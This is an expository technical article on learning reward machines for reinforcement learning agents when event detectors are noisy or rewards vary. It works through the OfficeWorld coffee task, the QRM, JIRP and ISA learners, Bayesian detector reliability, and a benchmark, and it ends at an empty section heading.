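# Learning reward machines from noisy event labels and random rewards

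## Reward machines and how they are learned from clean data

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that specifies when a reinforcement learning agent earns a reward. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Standard algorithms assume that the reward for a step depends only on the agent's present situation and its action. Many tasks break this assumption. For example, a delivery robot earns a reward for reaching an office only if it picked up the coffee beforehand. A reward machine changes state in response to high-level events, such as "coffee collected", so its current state records how far the task has advanced.

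Rodrigo Toro Icarte, Toryn Klassen, Richard Valenzano and Sheila McIlraith introduced reward machines in 2018, for cases where a person writes the machine by hand. From 2019 on, several groups showed how an agent can learn the machine from its own experience. Their methods work when the agent's sensors report every event correctly and the same behaviour always earns the same reward. Later work studies learning under noise because real sensors miss events or report events that did not happen, and real rewards fluctuate.

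### Event labels and traces

The usual model of an agent's environment is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$ with a starting state $s_0$, a set of actions $A$, and probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A labelled decision process adds a finite set $\mathcal{P}$ of propositions, each standing for an event, and a labelling function $L$. The event label $L(s, a, s')$ is the set of propositions that are true at that step. In practice the labels come from detectors, which are sensors, classifiers or rules that report whether a proposition is true. The reward function $R$ may be non-Markovian, which means that it can depend on the whole history of states and actions.

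An episode produces a trace $(\lambda, \rho)$, where $\lambda = \ell_0 \ell_1 \dots \ell_n$ is the sequence of event labels, starting with the label $\ell_0$ of the initial state, and $\rho = r_1 \dots r_n$ is the sequence of rewards. Some learners record only how the episode ended. For these learners, a trace is a goal trace if the agent completed the task, a dead-end trace if it failed beyond recovery, and an incomplete trace otherwise.

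Papers throughout this literature use OfficeWorld, a grid of 12 by 9 cells. The agent knows which cell it occupies and moves up, down, left or right. Some cells carry one of eight propositions: coffee, mail, office, decoration, and four marked places A to D. In the coffee task, the agent must fetch coffee and bring it to the office without stepping on and breaking a decoration. It receives a reward of 1 on delivery and 0 at every other step.

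*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives an episode that starts in cell (4,6). The agent goes left to the coffee machine at (3,6), returns to (4,6), and then moves down twice, through (4,5) to the office at (4,4). The last move earns a reward of 1. If the agent had gone straight down from (4,6), the same last move would have earned 0, so no function of the current cell and action can produce both rewards.

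### The machine for the coffee task

A reward machine consists of a finite set $U$ of states, an initial state $u_0$, a transition function $\delta$ and an output function $\sigma$. When the machine is in state $u$ and reads the event label $\ell$, it moves to $\delta(u, \ell)$ and outputs the reward $\sigma(u, \ell)$. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) calls a machine with numeric outputs a simple reward machine. The paper's general version outputs a reward function at each step, but the learning methods described here all work with numbers.

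Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020), in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, give a four-state automaton for the coffee task. The agent has no coffee in $u_0$ and carries coffee in $u_1$. From $u_0$, a label with coffee but no office leads to $u_1$, a label with both (possible on grids where the two share a cell) leads to the accepting state $u_A$, and a label with a decoration but no coffee leads to the rejecting state $u_R$. From $u_1$, any label with office leads to $u_A$, and a label with a decoration but no office leads to $u_R$. On every other label the machine stays in its current state, and it never leaves $u_A$ or $u_R$. Read as a reward machine, it outputs 1 on entering $u_A$ and 0 otherwise. Conditions such as "but no office" keep the machine deterministic by ensuring that no label satisfies edges to two different states.

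The successful episode runs through the machine as follows.

| Step | Cell | Event label | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4,6) | {} | $u_0 \to u_0$ | none |
| 1 | (3,6) | {coffee} | $u_0 \to u_1$ | 0 |
| 2 | (4,6) | {} | $u_1 \to u_1$ | 0 |
| 3 | (4,5) | {} | $u_1 \to u_1$ | 0 |
| 4 | (4,4) | {office} | $u_1 \to u_A$ | 1 |

Step 0 only sets the machine's state, because the agent has not yet acted. With a discount factor of 0.99, the episode's discounted return from the start is $0.99^3 \approx 0.97$. On the direct route the labels are {}, {}, {office}, so the machine stays in $u_0$ and outputs only zeros.

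A reward machine can distinguish any histories that a finite set of regular expressions can distinguish, which covers sequences, loops, alternatives and prohibitions. Because its memory is finite, it cannot keep an unbounded count, such as the number of times the agent has visited a cell.

### Why the machine's state makes ordinary Q-learning work

Suppose the agent bases its decisions on the pair $(s, u)$ of environment state and machine state. These pairs form a new decision process, the product of the environment and the machine, with transition probabilities

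$$p'\big((s',u') \mid (s,u), a\big) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } u' = \delta(u, L(s,a,s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and reward $\sigma(u, L(s,a,s'))$. Everything in that reward refers to the current pair and the current transition, so the reward is Markovian in the product. At (4,5) the agent is now in one of two different situations, $((4,5), u_0)$ or $((4,5), u_1)$, and the step down to the office earns 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, prove that every strategy has the same expected value in the product as in the original process. An optimal policy for the product therefore solves the original task, and it needs no memory beyond the machine's state. For the coffee task the price is small: 108 cells times four machine states make 432 pairs, and in half of them the task is already over.

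Q-learning, the standard algorithm here, keeps an estimate $q(s,a)$ of the discounted reward that follows action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it moves the estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Toro Icarte and his co-authors adapted it in 2018 as Q-learning for reward machines (QRM). QRM keeps one function $q_u$ for each machine state and updates all of them after every step. For a transition from $s$ to $s'$ with event label $\ell$, it applies to each $u$ in $U$

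$$q_u(s,a) \leftarrow q_u(s,a) + \alpha\Big[\sigma(u,\ell) + \gamma \max_{a'} q_{\delta(u,\ell)}(s',a') - q_u(s,a)\Big],$$

and it drops the term with the maximum when the episode or the task ends.

QRM gains from also updating the estimates for machine states that the agent is not in. Take $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, with all estimates at zero, and let the agent walk from (4,5) into the office without coffee. The agent is in $u_0$, where the step earns nothing. Under the reward machine, the same step in $u_1$ would have earned 1, so QRM raises $q_{u_1}((4,5), \text{down})$ to 0.1. When the agent next moves from (4,6) down to (4,5), $q_{u_1}((4,6), \text{down})$ rises to $0.1 \times 0.99 \times 0.1 = 0.0099$. The agent therefore starts learning the way to the office before it has found coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that the estimates converge to those of an optimal policy,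 provided the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. For state spaces too large for a table, they replace the separate functions with one neural network that takes the machine state as an extra input.

These borrowed updates take their rewards from the machine instead of the environment, so how well QRM works depends on how accurate the machine is. This matters when the agent also has to learn the machine.

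### Finding the smallest machine that fits every trace

Let $X$ be a set of recorded traces. A machine $\mathcal{H}$ is consistent with $X$ if, for every trace $(\lambda, \rho)$ in $X$, it outputs exactly the rewards $\rho$ when it reads the labels $\lambda$, written $\mathcal{H}(\lambda) = \rho$. A tree with a separate branch for every recorded sequence is consistent but predicts nothing about a new episode. Exact-consistency learners therefore look for a consistent machine with the fewest states.

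The machine is learned in a loop. The agent acts with the current hypothesis, using QRM or a similar algorithm, and compares each episode's trace with the hypothesis's output. It keeps the hypothesis until the two differ. The learner then adds that trace to $X$ as a counterexample and computes a new smallest consistent machine, and the agent continues with it.

On the coffee task, the learner's first hypothesis might be a one-state machine that always outputs 0. This fits every trace until the agent happens to deliver coffee, producing the labels {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office} and a final reward of 1. One state is still enough to explain that trace if the machine outputs 1 for every visit to the office. Then the agent walks to the office without coffee and earns nothing. A one-state machine would now have to output both 0 and 1 on the label {office}, so the learner needs a second state. The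 obvious two-state machine switches state on coffee. A less obvious one ignores coffee and switches on every empty label. The rewarded trace contains three empty labels and the unrewarded one two, so "an odd number of empty steps, then the office" fits both. A single bump into a wall, which leaves the agent in place and adds an empty label, is enough to refute this second machine on the next trip without coffee. The smallest machine that fits the traces therefore need not be unique, and the learner rules out wrong ones only as counterexamples accumulate.

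### JIRP and ISA

Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) present a learner of this kind, JIRP, in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. For $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, JIRP builds a propositional formula that is satisfiable exactly when some machine with $k$ states is consistent with $X$. It passes each formula to a SAT solver (a program that searches for satisfying assignments) and reads the machine off the first solution. Deciding whether a consistent machine with at most $k$ states exists is NP-complete, so the search can become very slow. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues used a polynomial-time substitute that starts from the tree of recorded sequences and merges states as long as the result remains consistent. This method does not guarantee a smallest machine. In OfficeWorld, averaged over four tasks, JIRP reached the optimal policy within 150,000 training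 steps. Q-learning with one extra bit per event, which records whether the event has occurred but not in what order, reached 60% of the optimal reward within 200,000 steps.

ISA (Induction of Subgoal Automata), by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, passes the traces to ILASP, a system that learns logic programs from examples. ILASP searches for the smallest set of transition rules that sends every goal trace to $u_A$, every dead-end trace to $u_R$ and every incomplete trace to neither. If no such set exists for the current number of states, ISA adds a state and tries again. ISA uses episode outcomes and ignores reward values. It relearns the automaton when the agent reaches the goal and the automaton is not in $u_A$, when the agent hits a dead end and the automaton is not in $u_R$, or when the automaton enters either state while the episode is still running.

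With clean data, ISA needs few counterexamples. Over 20 runs, each on 50 random grids, it learned the coffee automaton from an average of 8.7 examples, with a total learning time of 0.4 seconds. Larger tasks need many more examples and much more time. The task of visiting A, B, C and D in order, which requires six states, took 54.9 examples and 163 seconds. The hardest task in a second environment, which requires eight states, took 117 examples and about 6,200 seconds in the runs that finished. The other nine of the 20 runs reached the two-hour limit on a single search.

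A third approach lets the learner choose which event sequences to test. Rens and Raskin use Angluin's L\* algorithm, which queries the rewards for a particular sequence of events; the agent must then produce that sequence to answer the query. JIRP and ISA instead learn from whatever traces exploration produces.

### What the guarantees depend on

Xu and colleagues prove that the version of JIRP that finds smallest machines almost surely ends with a correct machine and an optimal policy. The true machine, which generates the rewards, fits every trace the agent can collect, so a smallest consistent machine never has more states than the true one. Each counterexample permanently rules out the current hypothesis, and only finitely many machines are no larger than the true one, so relearning must stop. If it stopped at a wrong machine, some possible episode would contradict that machine, and an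 agent that keeps exploring would eventually produce such an episode. The proof for ISA is similar and also relies on a finite set of candidate automata.

The result holds in the limit and requires episodes of at least $2^{|S|+1}(|U|+1)-1$ steps, where $|U|$ is the number of states in the true machine. For the coffee task, that is about $3 \times 10^{33}$ steps, while the OfficeWorld experiments with JIRP used 1,000.

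"Correct" here also means only that the learned machine agrees with the true one on every label sequence that can occur in the environment. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues point out that on a grid where every route to the office passes the coffee machine, ISA would return an automaton that ignores coffee, which is correct for that grid. They train on many random grids partly to avoid this. The traces also don't determine how the machine should respond to labels that never occur. In the machine that Toro Icarte and colleagues draw for the coffee task, a decoration in the office cell cancels the reward, whereas the automaton above would still accept. No decoration ever shares a cell with the office in the ISA experiments, so no trace can distinguish the two machines as long as the detectors make no mistakes.

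These methods assume that event detectors are perfect and that rewards are fixed. Parac and colleagues note that most methods for learning reward machines require an oracle that detects every event correctly, and *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) describes JIRP as relying on perfect knowledge of what is true in each part of the environment. The second assumption matters because an ordinary reward machine outputs one number for a given history, and JIRP checks that this number exactly equals the observed reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) give the example of an agent that sells ore at fluctuating prices, so the same sequence of events earns 0.95 in one episode and 1 in another. ISA reads only outcomes, so it instead assumes that each outcome is correctly marked as goal, dead end or incomplete. When either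 assumption is false, the true machine may no longer fit every trace, and the first step of the convergence proof fails.

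## Finding out which part of the data is random

When a trace contradicts the current reward machine, an exact-consistency learner replaces the machine. But if the data is noisy, the machine may be correct. A detector may have missed an event or reported one that didn't happen, the reward for the same behaviour may vary around a mean, the same event may lead to different task states at random, or the recorded outcome of the episode may be wrong. Each cause needs a different model, and a learner designed for one kind of noise can encode another kind in the machine as if it were part of the task.

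The causes are hard to tell apart because all of them can produce what Corazza and colleagues call prefix inconsistency, where two traces start with the same event labels but have different rewards for those steps. No ordinary reward machine can output both reward sequences, so the inconsistency proves that something is random but doesn't identify the source.

### Four sources of randomness

Detectors that miss events or report false ones produce event noise. The agent receives the correct reward, but the trace pairs it with the wrong labels. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* gives an example on a grid of two rows and five columns. The coffee is in the second cell of the top row, the office is in the fourth cell of the bottom row, and obstacles fill the two cells to the left of the office. The agent walks along the top row from the left corner to the fourth cell, steps down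 into the office and receives a reward of 1. The true labels are {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}. The faulty detectors report an obstacle in the coffee cell and a second office directly above the real one, so the recorded labels are {}, {coffee, obstacle}, {}, {office}, {office}. On these labels, the true reward machine enters its failure state at the coffee cell and never gives a reward.

Relearning the machine doesn't help, because the same labels can come with different rewards. Suppose that, as in OfficeWorld, an agent stays in place when it walks into a wall. If it walks into the wall above the fourth cell instead of stepping down, the detectors again report {office} twice, but the agent earns nothing. More specific symptoms of event noise are that the same path can produce different labels on different occasions, and that the agent can earn a reward even though the label for a required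 event is missing. Event noise is best represented by a noisy trace, which gives a probability for each event at each step.

Reward noise changes the reward amounts but leaves the labels correct. In Mining, the ore-selling task of Corazza and colleagues, the rewards for one label sequence vary within an interval around a mean. Even if no two traces contradict each other directly, an exact-consistency learner adds states to reproduce each number. JIRP timed out on Mining because it kept trying to infer larger machines. A known bound on the noise, such as a sensor's tolerance, helps with diagnosis because a reward outside the bound must have another cause. A stochastic reward machine, whose outputs are probability distributions, represents this kind of noise.

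When a task branches at random, the labels are correct and the rewards are exact, but the same events can lead to different situations. In *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Dohmen, Topper and colleagues (2022) modify the coffee task so that the coffee machine malfunctions 10% of the time and makes weak coffee, which earns 0 on delivery instead of 1. They represent such tasks with a probabilistic reward machine, whose next state is random. In the data, a few fixed reward values recur in stable proportions.

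With a single cup, a random reward at delivery would fit the data as well as random branching does. The two models differ when one draw affects several rewards. Suppose the robot fills a pot and delivers two cups from it, each earning a reward of 1 if the coffee is good. If 10% of pots are weak, both cups earn the reward in 90% of episodes and neither does in 10%. If each delivery instead failed independently 10% of the time, both would earn it in 81% of episodes, exactly one in 18% and neither in 1%. The average total reward is 1.8 in both cases, so a learner can detect the branching only from the correlation between the two rewards.

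Label and reward data also don't determine where the random draw happens. Dohmen and colleagues wrote a five-state machine in which it happens at the coffee machine. Their learner returned an equivalent four-state machine in which collecting coffee always leads to the same state and the draw happens at the office, with estimated probabilities of 0.91 for a reward of 1 and 0.09 for a reward of 0. They also prove that the draws can be moved out of the reward machine and into the environment, though this requires more states. Whether a task counts as random therefore depends partly on the available propositions. For example, an ordinary reward machine would be enough if there were a reliable detector for weak coffee.

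The fourth source, classification noise, affects the verdict on a whole trace. For example, the agent delivers the coffee, but a supervisor marks the episode as a failure. If errors occur in both directions, some failed episodes are also marked as successes. The usual model is a deterministic automaton whose verdict is reversed in the record with some probability. Parac and colleagues rule out classification noise by assuming that the agent always knows how an episode ended, which they consider reasonable when a human or another supervisor can judge the outcome accurately. Under their assumptions, an outcome that contradicts the true machine must come from wrong event labels. Corazza and colleagues cite a proof by Everitt and colleagues that learning is impossible if rewards can be corrupted arbitrarily, so some restriction of this kind is necessary.

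### How much a detection proves

Parac and colleagues describe each detector with two numbers. Its sensitivity $a$ is the probability that it fires when the event is present, and its specificity $b$ is the probability that it stays silent when the event is absent. The probability that a detection is correct also depends on the prior $\pi$, the share of steps at which the event is present. Bayes' rule gives

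$$P(\text{event} \mid \text{detector fires}) = \frac{a\pi}{a\pi + (1-b)(1-\pi)}.$$

Their example is an OfficeWorld grid with 108 cells, two of which contain coffee machines. The prior is 2/108, and the coffee detector has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99:

$$\frac{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108}}{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108} + 0.01 \times \frac{106}{108}} \approx 0.651.$$

The result is low because coffee is rare. Over 10,800 steps spread evenly across the grid, the agent spends 200 at a coffee machine, and the detector fires on 198 of them. It also fires on 106 of the other 10,600 steps, so only 198 of its 304 detections are correct. The detector is far more reliable when it doesn't fire. The agent is at a coffee machine on only 2 of those 10,496 steps, a probability of about 0.0002.

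The office occupies a single cell, so its prior is 1/108. An equally accurate office detector is therefore right only 48% of the time when it reports the office. A rule that accepts only events with a probability of at least 0.5 would discard every office detection.

The prior also depends on the agent's behaviour. Parac and colleagues estimate it from how often each proposition occurs in the environment. If a trained agent spent a tenth of its steps at a coffee machine, about 92% of the same detector's detections would be correct. A prior estimated from early random exploration can therefore be wrong for later data.

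*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of this work, sets the noise in its experiments by the probability that a detection is correct, because the same detector can be reliable for one event and unreliable for another. The levels used are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. With a prior of 2/108 and equal sensitivity and specificity, these levels require very accurate detectors, which are right about 99.8%, 99.5% and 98.1% of the time.

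Real detectors also differ in accuracy. Parac and colleagues replaced the simulated sensors with linear classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. They measured the classifiers by F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of events found. The average F1 score was 0.95 for mail but 0.59 for decorations.

### From detections to a noisy trace

Applying Bayes' rule to every detector at every step turns the readings into a noisy trace. Take the agent that starts at (4,6), where no detector fires, and moves left to the coffee machine at (3,6), where the coffee detector fires. Counting only coffee and office, the noisy trace is

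| Step | Probability of coffee | Probability of office |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.6513 | 0.0001 |

An ordinary trace would show {} and {coffee} and hide the 35% chance that the second label is wrong.

Parac and colleagues multiply the probabilities of a label's parts to get the probability of the complete label. At step 1, the label {coffee} has probability 0.6513 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.651. Multiplying assumes that, given the detectors' readings, each event depends only on its own detector and not on the other events. This assumption fails if two events exclude each other. Suppose both detectors fire on a map where no cell contains both coffee and an office. Multiplying 0.651 by 0.481 gives a 31% chance that both are present, although the map makes this impossible. The assumption also fails when detectors share a cause of error, such as a camera blinded by glare.

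Readings from the same place at different times are often related too. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) describes a mining robot that can't reliably distinguish gold from iron pyrite. The robot gives one cell a 0.3 probability of containing gold. If it treats each dig there as an independent chance, its probability of having found gold rises to 0.51 after two digs and to $1 - 0.7^k$ after $k$. But the cell either yields gold every time or never does, so the probability stays at 0.3. In the paper's experiments, a robot using the mistaken calculation kept digging in the same cell to increase its confidence.

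How much a second detection should change the probability of coffee depends on why the detector errs. Suppose the coffee detector fires twice in the same cell. If a poster in that cell looks like a coffee machine and triggers the detector every time, the probability remains 0.651. If each reading has an independent 1% chance of error, the second detection raises the probability to 0.995. Treating the visits as two separate chances of finding coffee gives $1 - 0.349^2 \approx 0.878$, which is wrong in both cases. Parac and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes this mistake, though they report little practical effect in their experiments.

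### Weak coffee or a faulty detector

Suppose that 1,000 traces show coffee followed by the office, and that 900 of them earn a reward of 1 while 100 earn 0. One explanation is that the detectors are perfect and the coffee machines make weak coffee 10% of the time. Another is that the coffee is always good, but 10% of coffee detections are false (the lowest noise level in the experiments of Parać and colleagues), so the robot sometimes arrives at the office without coffee.

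Both explanations give each such trace a 0.9 probability of earning a reward of 1. If $k$ of $n$ independent traces earn a reward, the probability of that sequence of results is $0.9^k \, 0.1^{n-k}$ under either explanation, so collecting more traces of this kind would not help distinguish them. A learner for probabilistic reward machines, which treats the labels as correct, would attribute the failures to the task in both cases.

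Repeating a path can show whether a delivery went unrewarded because of weak coffee or a false detection. In OfficeWorld the agent always moves in the intended direction, so it can retrace its steps exactly. If the coffee was weak, the repeat earns a reward with probability 0.9. If the detection was false, the path contains no coffee machine and never earns a reward, so a single reward rules out a false detection on that path. Each failed repeat is ten times as likely with a false detection as with weak coffee, so two failures turn even odds into 100 to 1 in favor of a false detection.

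Repetition is not always practical. Corazza and colleagues tested one method that replays each counterexample's path to average out the reward noise. It used 20 replays per counterexample on Mining, but on Harvest, a simulated farm whose condition changes at random, it got stuck trying to collect just five samples because the same sequence of states and actions rarely recurred.

The agent can find out whether the fault is local by visiting the other coffee machine. One machine might make 20% of its cups weak and the other none, which gives the same overall failure rate if the agent uses both equally. The most direct test is to check the detector by hand, particularly on trips that end without a reward. If coffee was present when the detector fired, a false detection did not cause the failure. Checking randomly chosen detections is much less efficient. Even if 10% are false, it takes 29 checks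 to bring the chance of finding no error below 5%.

The table below compares what each test would find, assuming that only one cause is at work and the office detector is perfect.

| Cause of the unpaid deliveries | Repeat an unpaid path | Use the other coffee machine | Check the detector on an unpaid trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both machines make 10% of cups weak | Pays 90% of the time | Pays 90% of the time | Coffee was present |
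| One machine makes 20% of its cups weak | Pays 80% of the time | Always pays | Coffee was present |
| The detector occasionally misfires | Never pays; the coffee label usually disappears | Always pays | No coffee |
| The detector always mistakes one cell for a coffee machine | Never pays; the coffee label returns | Always pays | No coffee |
| The record shows 10% of successes as failures | Pays 90% of the time | Pays 90% of the time | Coffee was present |

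None of these tests distinguishes weak coffee from a wrong verdict. To tell them apart, someone must inspect the delivered cup or judge the outcome again. Existing traces may also help. Weak coffee can turn a success into a failure but never the reverse, so a reward for reaching the office without a coffee label suggests a missed detection or a wrong verdict. Such traces can be rare. With the 99.8% accurate detector from above, there would be only about two for every 900 rewarded deliveries with a coffee label.

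Several causes can also occur together. If 5% of detections are false and 5% of real cups are weak, about 98 of 1,000 deliveries fail, 50 because there was no coffee and 48 because it was weak. Checking a sample of failures by hand then provides an estimate of how much each cause contributes.

### Matching symptoms to methods

| Symptom | Likely source | Representation | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
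| Labels change when the agent repeats a path, or rewards arrive without a required event | Event noise | Noisy traces with an ordinary reward machine | Parac and colleagues; *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* |
| With correct labels, rewards spread around a mean | Reward noise | Stochastic reward machine | Corazza and colleagues |
| With correct labels, a few exact rewards recur in stable proportions, and one draw may affect several later rewards | Random branching in the task | Probabilistic reward machine | Dohmen and colleagues |
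| With correct labels, a second judgement of the same episode reverses the recorded outcome | Classification noise | Deterministic automaton with an error rate for verdicts | Automaton inference that tolerates some misclassified traces |

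## How learners that must fit every trace fail when event labels are wrong

Exact-consistency learners converge on clean data because each counterexample permanently rules out a wrong machine. When event labels are wrong, a counterexample can permanently rule out the true machine. The recorded traces may then contradict each other, so that no machine fits them, or they may fit only a machine with extra states that encode the detectors' errors.

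### Identical labels with different outcomes

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues assume that the event labels seen during an episode determine whether it has ended and whether the agent has reached the goal, but a single missed detection can break this assumption.

The successful delivery has the correct labels {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}. If the detector misses the coffee, the recorded labels are {}, {}, {}, {}, {office}, but the episode still counts as a success. Before learning, ISA compresses the trace by removing empty labels and then merging identical neighbours, which leaves only {office}. According to *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an earlier paper on ISA, learning starts only when the agent first reaches the goal, so this trace could be the first example. If it is, the simplest automaton that accepts it goes straight from $u_0$ to $u_A$ on any label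 that contains office.

Next, the agent walks to the office without coffee. The compressed trace is {office} again, but this time the episode continues, so the automaton must not accept. A deterministic automaton always ends in the same state after the same labels, so one missed detection in two episodes is enough to produce traces that no such automaton can fit, however many states ISA adds.

False detections lead to the same contradiction. If the detector reports coffee in an empty corridor and the agent then reaches the office, the trace is {coffee}, {office} and the task is incomplete. Every real delivery produces the same two labels, but the task is complete. Most of the detector's errors are likely to be false detections, because coffee is rare.

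The two traces can conflict without being identical. Suppose the decoration detector misfires during a successful delivery, producing the trace {coffee}, {decoration}, {office}. In another episode, the agent really does break a decoration, and the trace {coffee}, {decoration} ends in failure. To fit the failed episode, the automaton must be in $u_R$ after those two labels. It can never leave $u_R$, so it cannot accept the successful delivery, which starts with the same labels.

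### Extra states that encode detector errors

An automaton can sometimes fit a corrupted trace if another event sets that trace apart. Suppose ISA has collected these five compressed traces:

| Compressed trace | Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| {coffee} | Incomplete | The agent is carrying coffee |
| {coffee}, {office} | Goal | The agent delivered coffee |
| {office} | Incomplete | The agent arrived without coffee |
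| {A}, {office} | Incomplete | The agent passed A and arrived without coffee |
| {A}, {coffee}, {office} | Incomplete | The agent passed A, the detector falsely reported coffee, and the agent arrived without any |

The four-state coffee automaton fits the first four traces but accepts the fifth, so the learner needs another state to fit all five. After {A}, the automaton cannot be in $u_0$, because coffee followed by the office would then lead to $u_A$. It cannot be in $u_1$ either, because the office alone would lead to $u_A$. The label {A} must therefore lead to a fifth state, in which collecting coffee no longer counts. The simplest version has no way out of this state, so an agent that passes A can never complete the task.

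An agent trained with this automaton learns to avoid A, so it rarely produces the episodes that would expose the error. If exploration takes it past A and it then delivers real coffee, it produces a goal trace with the labels {A}, {coffee}, {office}. This trace contradicts the fifth trace in the table, and from then on no automaton can fit all the traces.

Extra states also slow the search, so a learner that keeps adding them to fit errors can run out of time before it finds a machine, as JIRP did when rewards varied at random.

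### How quickly clean traces disappear

Suppose that each of $k$ detectors gives a wrong reading with probability $e$ at every step, independently of the others. A trace of $T$ steps depends on $kT$ readings, so the probability that it contains no error is

$$P(\text{clean}) = (1-e)^{kT}.$$

The coffee task depends on three detectors, for coffee, the office and decorations. The table gives the share of traces that are clean when one detector is noisy and when all three are.

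| Noisy detectors | Steps | Readings | $e$ = 0.1% | $e$ = 1% | $e$ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 99.5% | 95.1% | 59.0% |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 98.5% | 86.0% | 20.6% |
| 3 | 50 | 150 | 86.1% | 22.1% | 0.00001% |
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 60.6% | 0.66% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 500 | 1,500 | 22.3% | 0.00003% | practically 0 |

Half of all traces contain at least one wrong label after about 693 readings if the error rate is 0.1%, after 69 if it is 1%, and after fewer than 7 if it is 10%. With three detectors and an error rate of 1%, an episode reaches 69 readings in 23 steps.

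Compression doesn't change the exponent, because the detectors still take a reading at every step, including the steps whose labels ISA later removes. It does make some errors harmless. In a 50-step delivery where only the coffee detector is noisy, with a 1% error rate, and the agent meets no events other than coffee and the office, the formula gives a 60.5% chance of a clean trace. But a false coffee report on the way merges with the real one, because only empty labels separate them, so about 98% of such deliveries still compress to {coffee}, {office}.

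In this example, compression protects most of the successful traces from false coffee labels, but not the traces of trips without coffee. If the agent walks to the office in 50 steps without passing a coffee machine, the same detector reports coffee at least once before the office in 39% of cases. The false label has no real coffee label to merge with, so the trace looks like a delivery.

Compression can also leave the learner with no machine that fits, where before it could find a bad one. Without compression, the delivery with the missed coffee has four empty labels before the office, while the direct route {}, {}, {office} has two. A three-state machine can fit both traces by counting empty labels in cycles of three and giving the reward at the office only when the remainder is 1. Compression rules out this spurious solution, but it also gives the two traces the same labels despite their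 different rewards, so no machine can fit both.

An exact learner can lose the correct machine even when nearly all traces are clean, because it changes its machine only when it finds a counterexample. Once it has the correct machine, clean traces agree with it, so every later counterexample is a corrupted trace. If 98.5% of traces are clean, 1,000 episodes still include about 15 with errors, and any of these that contradicts the correct machine will make the learner replace it. A lower error rate only delays this.

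### The benchmark of Parac and colleagues

Parac and colleagues measured how event noise affects ISA as part of a larger comparison. They used three tasks in OfficeWorld and three in WaterWorld. In WaterWorld, the agent is a ball that moves among twelve other balls, two of each of six colours. The agent observes continuous positions and velocities instead of a grid cell, and its detectors report a ball's colour when the agent touches it.

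| Task | Goal | Step limit | Noisy detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Coffee, then the office | 500 | Coffee |
| CoffeeMail | Coffee and mail in any order, then the office | 500 | Coffee and mail |
| VisitABCD | A, B, C and D in order | 1,000 | A |
| RGB | Red, green and blue in order | 150 | Red |
| RG-B | Red before green, with blue at any time | 150 | Red |
| RGBC | Red, green, blue and cyan in order | 150 | Red |

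In this main configuration, noise affects only the detector for the first event the task requires. CoffeeMail can start with either of two events, so the detectors for both are noisy. Each OfficeWorld experiment used five sets of ten random maps, and each WaterWorld experiment used five random starting arrangements of the balls. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for reaching a dead end and 0 otherwise.

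All agents learned their policies with PPO, a standard algorithm that trains a neural network on batches of experience. ISA's network received the environment observation and the current state of the learned machine. For comparison, one agent used a correct handwritten machine, and another used a recurrent network instead of a machine.

### What sensor confidence means

The benchmark's noise level is a number called sensor confidence, which is 1.0, 0.9 or 0.8. Parac and colleagues describe it as "the probability of correct detection" and equate 0.8 with a 20% error rate, which sounds like a detector that is wrong on a fifth of its readings. But they also write that they chose the sensitivity and specificity to produce these values as posterior probabilities. A confidence of 0.8 would then mean that 80% of detections are correct, as in the 2024 version.

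Another of their experiments supports interpreting the confidence as a posterior probability. At a confidence of 0.8, they trained agents that treated an event as real only if its probability exceeded a fixed threshold. The agent with a threshold of 0.7 performed well on the coffee task, while the one with a threshold of 0.9 discarded every event. If 0.8 had instead been the detectors' accuracy on each reading, Bayes' rule would give a reported coffee a probability of about 7% on a grid with two coffee machines, and the agent with the 0.7 threshold would have discarded every event too.

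The accuracy that a given confidence requires depends on how rare the event is. If sensitivity and specificity both equal $c$, the posterior is $p$ and the prior is $\pi$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{c}{1-c} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

For coffee, with a prior of 2/108, a confidence of 0.8 corresponds to odds of $4 \times 53 = 212$ to 1 that a reading is correct, or one wrong reading in 213 (0.47% per step). A confidence of 0.9 corresponds to one in 478 (0.21%). A confidence of 0.8 therefore produces about one forty-third of the errors that a literal 20% error rate would. More frequent events need less accurate detectors to reach the same confidence. At a prior of 10%, a confidence of 0.8 corresponds to an accuracy of 97.3%. Each event has its own prior, so error rates differ between tasks.

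Even these accurate detectors produce many errors over a training run. At a confidence of 0.8, about 10% of 500-step episodes would have no wrong coffee reading, compared with 35% at 0.9. The benchmark's agents train on batches of 32,768 steps. If an agent spreads those steps evenly over the grid, one batch contains about 150 false coffee reports at 0.8 and 67 at 0.9. Each false report can create a contradiction if the agent then reaches the office before finding real coffee.

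### How ISA performed

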